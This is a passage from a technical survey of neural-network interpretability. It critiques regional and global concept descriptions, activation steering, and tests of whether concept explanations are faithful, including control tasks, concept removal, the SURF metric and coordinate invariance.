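The MFA beat the SAEs in all eight rows, but it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own kind of input, while the SAEs were large and general-purpose. The trained subspace, a global linear description that applies to every input, did best in six rows. So a good global subspace exists for most of these variables, and the unsupervised global methods failed to find it.

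In an ablation in the paper's appendix, a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for the whole space, scored the same as the MFA on the facts about places, so the MFA's gain over SAEs on those tasks can't come from having regions. In Gemma, the centres alone also scored about as well as the full MFA on these facts (e.g. 86% for continents). It seems one can find a city's continent either from the region its activation falls in or from a few global directions.

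On MCQA, the single analyzer reached about 35% in both models. The group takes this as evidence that harder variables need local descriptions. But the single analyzer had 25 or 50 directions in total, while the MFA had that many in each of at least 100 regions. Principal components, which are also global, scored 77.9% and 74.3%, and the second score was higher than the MFA's. The MFA's advantage over the single analyzer may be due more to its larger number of directions than to their being local.

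### Steering toward a centre

The second evaluation tested whether the centres can change what the models write. To move an activation toward a centre, the researchers used

x_new = (1 − α)·x + α·μ_k = x + α·(μ_k − x)

The second form shows that the direction of the push depends on the input. In the two-region example, an activation at (3, 0) moves right to the centre at (5, 0), while one at (7, 0) moves left. An ordinary steering vector would push both in the same direction.

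The researchers moved the activations toward each of 250 random centres per layer while the models continued the prompt "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched a description of the region. The baselines were SAE features and differences of means. With the best α for each centre, the median combined score was roughly twice that of the baselines in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in Llama's earlier layer. Putting the concept in the prompt and using ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, both worked better than the centres.

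All these scores are low. In a preliminary run on Gemma, the centres averaged 0.24 and the SAE features 0.20 on a scale that goes up to 2. The methods also had different targets, since each centre had to express its region's theme and each SAE feature its description. A broad theme like films is probably easier to work into a sentence than an obscure feature.

Moving toward a centre also erases part of the original activation. At α = 0.5, half of its difference from the centre is gone. The test wouldn't reveal this loss, because the phrase "I think that" contains little worth keeping. The test also used only the centres, so selected examples are the only evidence that the directions *within* a region steer the model meaningfully.

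### When one steering vector is enough

A single global vector steers some behaviours well and others badly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for geometric properties that predict how well steering works for a given behaviour. The thesis covers 36 sets of yes/no or A/B questions about behaviours such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. For each question, Braun recorded the activation of Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 after the answer that shows the behaviour and after the other answer. The difference between the two activations is Δ_i, and the steering vector s is the average of 250 such differences. Adding s to the activations should make the model favour the behaviour on 500 new questions.

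Steering lowered the score of the desired answer relative to the other answer for about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

The first predictor is the average cosine between the individual differences and s. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with their average, (1, 0). Among the 36 datasets, those with a higher average cosine tended to have larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

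Individual differences point well away from the steering vector s even in the most steerable datasets. Braun reports that they are about twice as long as s in those datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with s would equal the length of s divided by that length. Their lengths vary fairly little within a dataset, so the average cosines should be roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least. A typical difference is then about 60° from s in the most steerable datasets and more than 75° in the least, so a direction can evidently be useful without describing any single example well.

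The second predictor is how well s separates the two groups of activations. Projecting every activation onto s gives two sets of numbers, and their separation is

d′ = |difference of the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

Steering was also more reliable when d′ was higher. In less steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along s. Linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier that also accounts for the groups' spread, still found a direction that separated them completely. This is weak evidence of a better direction, because each fit had 4,096 weights and only 1,000 activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that separation in the training activations predicts how well steering works.

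Braun concludes that steering fails when one linear direction doesn't describe a behaviour well. Low agreement between activation differences is not enough to justify regional vectors, though, because it can have other causes. In the A/B datasets, each difference also contains the difference between the two letters, whose sign depends on which letter labels the answer showing the behaviour. If this part is perpendicular to the behaviour's part and twice as long, each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the behaviour's direction, even when that direction is identical in every question. Splitting the data into regions then wouldn't improve on the global vector.

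In the thesis, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better on average. The vectors from seven kinds of prompt had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. So agreement helps predict which behaviours one can steer, but some other property of those behaviours may explain both. A direct test would cluster the differences for a behaviour that is difficult to steer, fit one vector per cluster, and compare these vectors with the global one on new questions.

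### Reasoning, recall and further training

One direction can also be enough to tell inputs apart. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) recorded the activation of Qwen3-0.6B at the last token of 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched roughly for length. At the best of 28 layers, the difference-of-means direction classified 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly, or all but one of 400. A logistic regression on all 1,024 entries of the activation did equally well.

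The difference of means tied with logistic regression, so it is as good as a trained probe here. Nabi interprets the tie as evidence that the distinction is one-dimensional, but a logistic regression for a yes-or-no label has one weight vector, so it also uses a single direction. The relevant comparison would have been with a nonlinear or regional classifier, though one mistake in 400 left little room for improvement.

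The direction may also have little to do with reasoning. A classifier that used only word frequencies was 96% accurate, presumably because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words. Length alone gave 65% accuracy, and a probe trained on random labels performed at chance.

In the second half of the study, Nabi tested whether the direction survives further training by comparing the model with a public version that others had trained on school mathematics problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The cosine between the differences of means before and after this training averaged 0.453 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. A direction refitted to the trained model still classified with 99.5% accuracy, so the distinction remained linearly decodable, but along a different direction.

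The study never scores the old direction on the trained model, so it doesn't show that the old direction no longer separates the groups. Suppose that the activations vary equally in every direction and that the new direction separates the groups by ten standard deviations. If the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.453, the old one still separates the groups by about 4.5 standard deviations, enough to rank a random problem above a random question 99.9% of the time. At a cosine of 0.17, this falls to about 89%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how far apart the groups are as well as on the cosine.

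These results come from one small model and one trained version of it. Activations as a whole also moved. By the last layer, the cosine between the old and new activations for the same prompt averaged only 0.49. This would affect regional descriptions too, because μ_k and W_k are fixed vectors fitted to the old activations. A gradient avoids the problem because it is recomputed from the current network.

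### How many regions

The number of regions sets how local an MFA is. An MFA with one region is a global factor analyzer. If there are as many regions as activations, each centre is an activation, so the fit is perfect but the model doesn't summarise the data. The table gives the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia for the settings Shafran and colleagues tried.

| Model and layer | SAE | 1,000 regions | 8,000 regions | 32,000 regions |
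|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

The paper states that SAEs always had the lower error, but its figures show otherwise for Llama's layer 8 at every size and for Gemma's layer 18 at the largest. It also describes diminishing returns beyond 8,000 regions, but they appear to diminish partly because the paper compares an eightfold increase in regions with a fourfold one. In Gemma's layer 6, each doubling cut the error by about 6.5% up to 8,000 regions and 5.5% beyond that. Layer 18 was the only layer where the gain per doubling fell by more than half, from 4.8% to 2.2%.

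If curvature were the only source of error, adding regions would reduce the error much faster, at least in a simple case. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and we approximate it with equal straight segments. The largest gap between circle and segment is 0.29 with four segments and 0.08 with eight, so doubling the number cuts the squared error to about a fifteenth. A single region with two directions would contain the whole circle. The slow decline in the language models suggests that much of the remaining error comes from variation in more than ten directions, so giving each region more directions might help more than adding regions.

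Splitting also leaves less data for each region. The 100 million training activations average 100,000 per region at the smallest setting of 1,000 regions, and 3,125 at the largest of 32,000. Even 3,125 is plenty for estimating ten directions, but regions that cover rare contexts may get far fewer. In Llama, each region needs 45,056 numbers for its centre and directions, so 32,000 regions need 1.4 billion numbers for one layer of a model with eight billion parameters.

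Naming also gets harder, because someone has to interpret 32,000 centres and 320,000 directions. Individual regions become more specific, especially in Gemma, where many cover a single word, but a broad concept such as emotion is then split across several regions that someone has to regroup. Proximity is only a rough guide to which regions belong together. In the 8,000-region models, a language model classified 61% of sampled regions as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% as sharing a theme with all three.

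People also find directions harder to label than regions. Three annotators without special training agreed perfectly on whether each of 29 regions was broad or narrow. Graduate and doctoral students in language processing agreed less on whether each of 58 directions reflected meaning or grammar, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For steering, the larger MFAs had no consistent advantage over the one with 1,000 regions, so the best number of regions depends on the purpose. An MFA with any number of regions may poorly describe text unlike its training data. It still assigns each activation from such text to the best-fitting region, even if the fit is poor, and a high reconstruction error is then a sign that the region's centre and directions don't apply.

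## Tests of whether a local explanation is faithful

A high reconstruction error is evidence that a description doesn't fit an activation, but a low error is much weaker evidence that the network uses what the description contains. Fidelity means reproducing the network's outputs, while faithfulness means reflecting the computation behind them. Nobody knows that computation in advance for a large network, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and an explanation can pass each of them for the wrong reason.

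### Concept accuracy on new data

The simplest test scores a concept model on held-out labelled inputs. A high score means the concept is readable from the activations. But high accuracy is easy to achieve when the concept is rare. If 5% of photographs contain stripes, a model that always predicts "absent" is 95% accurate. The AUC avoids this problem because it is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

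A concept vector with a high AUC may still depend heavily on the images used to fit it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts to the same scene classifier twice, first using photographs from ADE20k and then from Pascal. The average AUC was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. In another experiment, they explained each scene by the concepts that best predicted it. The concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" when they used Pascal.

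Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both read a concept well, because a reading direction also cancels other signals that occur with the concept. The low cosine therefore doesn't by itself show that either vector fails to read the concept. Scoring each vector on the other's collection would show whether it still does so there.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) also gives a way to estimate this risk without new concept labels. The method trains a classifier to tell the activations of the two image collections apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance between the collections is about 2(1 − 2ε), which ranges from 0 when the classifier does no better than chance to 2 when it is always right. Across four sets of synthetic images, this distance correlated above 0.9 with the error of the concept models on the other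 sets. The distance could overstate the risk elsewhere, because two collections may differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

### Good predictions from meaningless concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues mainly study post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These convert the activations of a frozen network into concept scores and feed only those scores to a newly trained classifier. Researchers often judge these models by the classifier's accuracy, but random concepts can give similar accuracy.

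For example, suppose an activation has two entries, a₁ and a₂, and the "concept scores" use arbitrary weights, c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. The classifier can recover the original entries as a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7, and then ignore the concepts. If the activations vary in only m dimensions, m random scores are enough to recover them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, random scores did nearly as well as the same number of scores with meaningful names.

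Schmalwasser's group replaced the trained classifier with the correct fixed rule, such as "red, striped and square means class 7", to expose such cases. They used synthetic pictures of single objects in 36 classes, so random guessing would be right 3% of the time.

| Training data for the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
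| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very different images, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With the trained classifier, none of the failures are visible. Grounding DINO, an object detector, also shows why plain concept accuracy is a weak test. It rarely detected the concepts, but "absent" is usually the right answer when each object has only one colour and one shape.

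The paper derives a condition under which wrong labels do no harm. Let c̃(x) be the label from a model such as CLIP, c*(x) the true label and f(x) the activation. The concept scores stay faithful if

average over x of (c̃(x) − c*(x))·f(x) = 0

so the labels can contain errors as long as the errors are unrelated to the activations. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it sees water breaks the condition.

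Random label flips also violate the condition that label errors be uncorrelated with the activations, although the paper treats these flips as harmless. If a share p of the labels flips, the error averages +p where the concept is absent and −p where it is present, so the error correlates with the concept and with any activation entry that encodes it. In a least-squares fit, the flips multiply the covariance between labels and activations by 1 − 2p. With 25% of the labels flipped, the concept vector becomes half as long but keeps its direction. The direction of the errors therefore matters more than whether they correlate with the activations.

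This may be why the proposed correlation measure ranks the labellers badly. Grounding DINO ranks first because it had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but it had by far the worst accuracy under the fixed rule.

### Fidelity at the input and at a distance

The usual test of a surrogate is how well it predicts the network's output near the input. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) draw points uniformly within a radius r of the input and measure how well the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's. On a two-dimensional dataset, LIME matched the classifier worse near the input than across the whole dataset. The version they tested samples from the whole dataset and only weights nearby points more heavily, so global patterns can obscure local ones.

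They instead searched for the nearest point at which the classifier's prediction changes, and sampled around that point. On a credit dataset, this raised the average local score from 0.67 to 0.85, while narrowing LIME's kernel raised it only to 0.70.

A surrogate can pass this test trivially if the whole neighbourhood belongs to one class, because it only has to predict that class everywhere. The radius r is also misleading in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, only about 1 in 38,000 uniformly drawn points lies within 90% of the radius, so a score for points "within r" almost entirely reflects points at a distance close to r.

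Fidelity measured as an absolute error has a similar problem, because every explanation with the right value at the input has a small error nearby. For g(h) = h² at h = 1, a step of 0.01 raises the score by 0.0201. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.02, and an explanation with the wrong sign predicts a fall of 0.02. Their errors, 0.0001 and 0.0401, are both small next to a score of 1, but they are 0.5% and 200% of the actual change. At a step of 1, the gradient's error is 33% of the change. Plotting this percentage against distance also identifies maps that are exact at the input but wrong beside it, such as the held-constant map for x·σ(x).

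The explanation can change with the radius. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), the accuracy of linear surrogates tended to fall as the radius grew, and one coefficient changed from negative to positive. A reader who sees results for only one radius would not know that the sign depends on it.

*Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) found that gradients predict the effect of changing activations in GPT-2-style models, but only up to a limited size of change. It also proposes a check that doesn't need a gradient, which compares the effect of making two changes at once with the sum of their separate effects. If the two differ, the changes are too large for a linear explanation.

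### High fidelity without the network's advantage

A surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network better than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those predictions. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear regression and 67% for the surrogate.

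A linear surrogate cannot have a smaller squared error than linear regression on the data used for fitting, because linear regression minimizes that error among linear models. The gap of 11 percentage points is more surprising. If all the scores came from the fitting data, a linear trend would account for 11 of the 13 points of error in the network, and a simple linear correction would have removed most of that error. The network may have been poorly trained, or the scores may come from different data, so a gap this large may be unusual.

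Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. In that range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the richest tenth, the surrogate had the lower error, at 0.84 compared with 0.93. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so fidelity didn't reflect this reversal.

These results are a reason not to treat fidelity as evidence that an explanation has found why the network succeeds. Fidelity is still a valid measure of agreement with the network, because a good explanation of a wrong prediction should reproduce the mistake. Eshbaugh tested only global surrogates, but the same problem could arise with local explanations. A linear fit that explains 92% of the variation around an input leaves out 8%, which could contain whatever the network learned beyond a simple rule.

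### Removing a concept and checking that it is gone

A common causal test removes a probe's direction from the activation and checks whether the network's accuracy falls. With ŵ as the probe's direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing the direction a probe reads usually leaves the concept in place. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that entry gives (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the network uses the first entry, its accuracy collapses even though h still contains y. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it depends on y completely.

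Jiang tested this on small networks that track a running state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then repeated the removal, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone.

Removing the whole set of directions instead of just one changed the conclusions. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random sets with the same number of directions eliminated at most 4%. Jiang matched random directions for how much the activations vary along them only when removing single directions,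 not sets.

One network was an exception. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe was 51% accurate on a yes-or-no question, but the network still solved the task. The main risk with a global probe is that it can accurately decode information that the network doesn't need at that layer. Testing the probe on more data doesn't reveal this problem, because the information is there.

A gradient by definition predicts the effect of sufficiently small steps, so it will always pass a causal test that uses tiny ones. For the test to be informative, the steps have to be about as long as the differences between real activations. Even a large step that has the predicted effect can mislead, because it may act through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as Jiang notes, citing earlier work.

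### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion tests apply the same idea to a ranked list of concepts. In *FACE* (2025), concept deletion removes the most important concepts one by one and tracks the drop in accuracy. Concept insertion starts from a blank activation and adds them back. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

The drop in accuracy from removing the top concepts should be compared with the drop from removing random ones, since removing any concept can lower accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), removing the top three concepts reduced accuracy to 12.9%, while removing three random ones that also favoured the prediction reduced it to 47.8%. Keeping only the top three preserved 79.2%, compared with 54.9% for random ones. But if the class score is a sum of concept contributions, removing the largest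 ones necessarily lowers that score the most, so the test mostly confirms that the contributions were sorted correctly.

Deletion also has to remove the right amount. Suppose the "snow" entry is 4 in photographs without snow and 6 in photographs with it, and the class score rises by one for each unit. Setting the entry to zero lowers the score by 6, but removing the snow would lower it by only 2. An entry of zero also never occurs in real photographs, so a more complicated network could respond to it arbitrarily.

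Deleting parts of an input can make it unfamiliar to the network, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the network on the altered inputs. ROAD fills in the deleted parts with plausible values, and its developers also found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Retraining is a drawback when testing faithfulness, because the test then measures a different network from the one being explained.

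### Predicting the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (presented at the CVPR conference in 2026), reject deletion tests for these reasons. Their alternative, SURF, asks whether someone could calculate the network's output from the explanation alone. For class i, an explanation consists of concept directions V_i and importances α_i. SURF multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds up the results:

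ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k}·P(h; V_i)_k

P(h; V_i)_k is the strength of concept k in activation h. Nothing in the formula requires training, so the test can't repair a bad explanation. SURF then compares the predicted scores with the real ones for *all* classes, using two measures. One is the average absolute error in the class scores. The other converts the scores into probabilities p and p̂ and computes

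½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

which is the share of probability in the wrong place. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2, even though both favour the same class.

Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF on three explanations of known quality. The first was perfect because it used the final layer's own weights, the second had random importances, and the third had random importances and directions. SURF's probability error was 0, 0.862 and 0.883 respectively. An older measure, from the concept method ICE, ignores importances, so it gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score. Another, from ConceptSHAP, has a trainable component, and one version of it rated completely random explanations much better than perfect ones.

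They then compared seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing five concepts per class. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 that classifies objects.

| Method | Probability error | Score error | Rank correlation | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
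| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

MCD and HU-MCD describe each concept with several directions instead of one, which helps them use five concepts well. The ranking doesn't hold in every test, since MCD had a smaller score error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16) for predicting face attributes.

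Five of the seven methods choose the network's top class at least 90% of the time, yet Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none is faithful. One reason for the large errors is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so they have little chance of predicting the class's score for other images.

The scale of the importances also matters. Suppose the real class scores are 6, 2 and 1, and an explanation gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The order and proportions are right, but the probability error is 0.54. Some methods compute importance with sensitivity analysis or Shapley values, which aren't in units that one can multiply into a class score. SURF's penalty for this is appropriate if people are supposed to add up the contributions themselves, but a bad result doesn't necessarily mean that the concepts are wrong. Scale can't fully explain the bad results, though, because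 the rank correlations are also low for every method, and a common change of scale wouldn't affect them.

SURF can't detect whether an explanation means anything to a person. The perfect explanation in the check uses the final layer's own weights and passes with no error, but its direction only means "whatever the network calls a zebra."

A bigger limitation for local explanations is that SURF works only at the final layer, where the gradient of a class score is the same for every input. A local explanation of the output has no advantage over a global one there, so the benchmark can't show whether local directions are more faithful in earlier layers.

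### Stability

Stability tests change the input slightly, recompute the explanation and measure how similar the two versions are. A large difference can indicate noise. However, a global probe gets a perfect score even if it is unfaithful, because its explanation is the same for every input. The tests can also penalize a faithful local explanation, which should sometimes change abruptly, for instance when a ReLU unit switches on.

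Repeating the fit at the same input is more informative. The 2021 study of surrogates fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a new random sample, and compared their coefficients. The network and the input stay the same, so any differences must come from sampling. If the explanation is stable under resampling but changes with the input, the change probably reflects the network.

Mollapour and colleagues score stability separately from fidelity and faithfulness. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the strength of a concept-relevant perturbation and the size of the resulting shift. Correlation ignores scale, so the score would be the same if every shift were ten times smaller.

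### Control tasks and selectivity

All these tests need a baseline for what a method can achieve with meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) provide one for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word.

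They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second can learn meaningless labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find the word that another word grammatically depends on, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

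Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The first layer probably makes individual words easier to identify and so easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a prompt-based probe, which reached 74.5% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is also unlike real language, in which a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

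A control is useful only if a probe can learn it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some tests used only word sequences absent from training. No probe could predict their random labels, so the control scores were negative, and selectivity (the real probe's score minus the control score) exceeded the real probe's score. Reporting the real and control scores separately avoids this confusion.

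### Shuffled labels in a local fit

Random controls matter more for local fits because each input gets its own weights. A least-squares fit with d weights explains on average about d/n of the variance of n shuffled labels when d is smaller than n. Suppose each activation has 768 entries. A global probe trained on 1,000 photographs with 196 positions each has 196,000 labels, so it explains only about 0.4% of the variance when they are shuffled. A regional fit to 3,000 activations explains about 26%, and a fit to the 196 positions of one photograph can explain all of it, as shown earlier.

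*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues against using control tasks for its probes of how language models count letters, partly on the grounds that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise. That may be true with many examples, but the calculation shows that this capacity depends on the ratio of weights to labels.

Shuffling the labels of individual positions is too weak a control for an image, though. Real outlines are compact, and neighbouring positions have similar activations, so almost any compact shape is easier to fit than scattered dots. A better control uses the outline from a different photograph, which keeps the typical shape and size and breaks only the link to the object.

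*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this principle to language models. Its probes predict success from activations at different points in a chain of reasoning, but position alone also helps predict success. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, so they must use information other than position.

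The main risk with global probes is finding a concept that doesn't affect the network's output. High selectivity doesn't rule this out, because a probe can predict such a concept much more accurately than random labels. The causal test is therefore most important for global probes, and the shuffled-label test is most important for local fits.

### A fair comparison of local and global methods

A researcher who has 1,000 photographs of outlined cars and wants to test whether local vectors describe "car" better than a global one should give both methods the same labels. A local vector fitted to a test photograph has used that photograph's outline, which the global probe has never seen. The researcher could withhold the outline from both methods and use the local vector from the training photograph with the most similar activations. Alternatively, the researcher could fit the local vector to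 the outline, train the global probe further on it, and test both on a second photograph of the same car.

The researcher should then swap the outlines between photographs and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalties and stopping times. If the local method keeps its advantage with the wrong outlines, that advantage comes from the method's flexibility and not from the concept.

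A researcher can test how far from a photograph each explanation stays accurate by moving the photograph's activation toward that of another in small steps. At each step, the researcher uses both methods to predict the change in the network's output and plots each method's error as a share of the actual change. A concept vector has no natural scale, so each method needs one scaling factor chosen on the training photographs. Summing the errors and the changes over many pairs before dividing prevents division by nearly zero. If the curves cross, the global direction becomes the better description at that distance.

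The causal test should push activations equally far along the local direction and the global probe's direction, because a longer step can make a failed edit succeed even as the linear prediction becomes less accurate. Pushing the same distance in random directions shows how much of the effect any push of that size would produce.

Published comparisons usually omit several of these controls. In the studies discussed earlier, Mikriukov and colleagues tested their single-image vectors without held-out images or wrong outlines, Shafran and colleagues compared methods trained on different data, and Hernandez and colleagues edited with longer steps than their fitted map implied. Shuffled labels and a plot of error against distance are missing most often, although they are the most direct checks of whether a local fit has found anything real and how far it applies.

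## Comparing concept explanations across models

Researchers often support an explanation by finding the same result in a second network, which requires comparing concept vectors from the two networks. These vectors can't be compared entry by entry, because the thirtieth entry of an activation in ResNet-50 has nothing to do with the thirtieth entry in a vision transformer, and the two activations may differ in length. Equal lengths don't solve the problem, because two networks can compute exactly the same function while the angles between concept vectors in one network differ from those in the other.

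### The same probes at a different angle

Suppose that a layer's activations have two entries, that the probe for "striped" has the weights (1, 0), and that the probe for "furry" has the weights (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is 0. Now build a second network that stores h′ = A·h instead of h, with

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

so that the activation (3, 2) becomes (5, 2). If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, replace M with M·A⁻¹. This undoes the change, and the two networks give the same output for every input.

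To keep their predictions, the probes have to change as well:

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ·w

The "striped" probe becomes (1, −1), while the "furry" probe stays (0, 1). For the activation above, "striped" still scores 5 − 2 = 3 and "furry" still scores 2. Every prediction is unchanged, but the cosine between the probes is now about −0.71. The two concepts would therefore seem unrelated to someone who studied only the first network and opposed to someone who studied only the second.

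The directions that *write* the concepts instead change by v′ = A·v. They also started as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of +0.71. The second network is the one from the opening section, where the reading and writing directions for a concept were 45° apart. In the first network they coincide, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no rule can convert reading directions into writing directions consistently under every such change. The conversion requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

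This affects several earlier methods, including TCAV, which uses the dot product of a gradient and a probe's weights. Both change by the same rule, so their dot product isn't preserved. If the output is the "furry" entry alone, its sensitivity to "striped" is 0 in the first network and −0.71 in the second. Replacing the probe's weights with a difference of means makes the dot product the same in both networks.

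The effect of removing a probe's direction also depends on the coordinates. In the first network, removing "striped" turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). In the second, it turns (5, 2) into (3.5, 3.5), which corresponds to (0, 3.5) in the first network's coordinates. Both removals eliminate "striped", but the second also raises "furry" from 2 to 3.5.

### Which claims survive which changes

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a network's representations is incomplete unless it specifies which changes of coordinates count as only redescribing the same representations. They consider three groups of changes, each containing the next, so the changes in each row of the table preserve everything that those in the rows above preserve.

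| Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | The number of dimensions that the activations span, whether one subspace contains another, canonical correlations |
| Rotation or reflection, one common scale factor, plus a shift | Angles between directions, nearest neighbours, the leading principal components |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering step, reconstruction error |

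The first row includes whether an unpenalised linear probe with an offset can read a concept. Whether a ridge probe can read it goes in the last row, because the ridge penalty depends on the length of the weight vector. If an activation becomes ten times larger, the probe needs a weight only a tenth as large, which reduces the penalty on that weight to a hundredth of what it was.

Researchers can't always choose the strictest group, because the architecture may already allow more transformations. In an attention layer, the match between two tokens is the dot product of a *query* vector and a *key* vector. Tripling the first entry of every key and dividing the first entry of every query by three leaves all the matches unchanged. But it turns the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Rotary position encoding, which many language models use,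 restricts these changes but still allows stretching some pairs of entries and not others. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored tokens based on the cosines between their keys, so two versions of a model that compute the same function could discard different tokens.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one particular set of trained weights are facts about the model people actually use. But they think anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion should first show that the angles are stable across training runs. A cosine of −0.71, for example, may accurately describe one trained network without being a property of the function it computes.

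### Comparing through shared inputs

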